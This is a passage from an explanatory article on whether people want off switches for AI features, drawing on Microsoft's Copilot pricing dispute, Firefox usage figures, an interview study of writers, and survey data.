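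Maddocks mentions a setting for disabling Copilot that was available from January 2025. A customer who used it but stayed on the new plan would still have paid the higher price. To find the cheaper option, she had to start canceling her subscription. Neither regulator objects to Copilot itself, and the dispute is not about whether customers could turn it off.

Microsoft knows how many Australians switched to Classic while the plan was hidden and how many switched after the refund offer, when an email told them about it. Comparing the two figures could show how much visibility matters. A large jump would mean that many customers had kept Copilot only because they didn't know they could refuse it. The number who switched wouldn't measure dislike of AI, though, since people who liked Copilot might have switched to save 50 dollars. Firefox's switch is free, so price doesn't affect its usage figures.

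### What writers ask for

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden settings by surveying or interviewing people. Reza and colleagues asked 15 writers in interviews which parts of their work they wanted to keep AI out of, and compared the answers with 109 research papers on AI writing tools published between 2018 and 2024.

The writers most wanted to keep control of whatever they saw as their main contribution. This was the ideas and the plan for those who focused on content, such as academics, and the sentences for those who focused on form, such as novelists.

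| Part of the work | Writers focused on content | Writers focused on form |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | Keep this for themselves | Accept prompts or settings as a starting point |
| Putting ideas into sentences | Happy to delegate much of it | Keep this for themselves |
| Revising | Welcome help with clarity and length | Want little help, especially where they break rules on purpose |

The same person can want control over one kind of writing and be willing to delegate another. One novelist felt the most ownership over "how sentences are sculpted", but was willing to delegate most of the writing of a research paper because the format was so rigid. A single setting would not suit all of this writer's documents.

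The writers also gave up more control when they were short of time, cared little about the text, lacked confidence in a skill or trusted the AI to do the work well. One would give AI "almost all the work" on an unimportant email but very little on an important project. Another saw the irony in pressing a key to write "Yours sincerely" but was happy to let Gmail complete it.

Some answers differ from the average results of experiments. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon found that suggestions matched to a writer's style increased ownership on average, but one professional writer told Reza and colleagues that an AI trained to imitate their style would make them feel "a little violated". An average can rise even when some people object strongly, and most participants in the experiment may have cared less about their style than a professional does.

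Several writers wanted to switch AI off for a while so that suggestions wouldn't break their concentration. The novelist also wanted to turn off particular kinds of help, such as corrections to deliberate comma errors. Many of the systems in the 109 papers waited for the writer to ask for help, but none had an off switch that people could use during normal work. The researchers think a request button doesn't fully replace an off switch, because it doesn't let writers decide which parts of their style the AI may change. Partly because of this gap in the research, companies' usage figures are almost the only evidence on off switches.

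The interviews show why people want different controls, but not how many people want each. All 15 writers were between 18 and 34, lived in North American or European cities and had used ChatGPT, so the interviews left out people who refuse to use AI. The writers were also describing what they would like, and might not use an off switch if they had one.

### Why answers and usage figures disagree

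Surveys of the general public have more respondents but broader questions. According to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, which Enzor-DeMeo cites, about half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, and 59% are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Because these shares add up to about 109%, at least about 9% of adults both use chatbots and lack that confidence, and the real overlap is probably larger.

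The share of Americans who distrust AI companies (59%) and the share of Firefox users who turn anything off (4%) measure different things. Firefox has users all over the world, who may differ from American adults. People can distrust AI companies because of jobs, fraud or military uses, none of which a browser setting would change. They may also leave Firefox's features on because they trust Mozilla more than most companies or like its translations.

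People can tell a survey that they want "more control over AI" with almost no effort and without giving anything up, and each may be thinking of something different, such as a setting, a law or a say at work. To block AI in Firefox, a person has to know about the panel, find it and accept losing whatever it blocks. Surveys therefore tend to overstate how many people would use such a control, while usage figures can miss people who would use it if doing so were easier.

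Researchers could ask the same people whether they want AI features and whether they have blocked them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 Firefox users say they would rather have no AI features, but only 10 of those 300 have blocked them. The researchers could then show a randomly chosen half of the other 290 where the switch is. If 120 of those 145 people then blocked the features, most of the gap would have come from people not knowing about the switch or not bothering to look for it. If only 10 did, the rest probably either didn't care enough to make two clicks or wanted something the switch doesn't do, and the researchers should ask them which.
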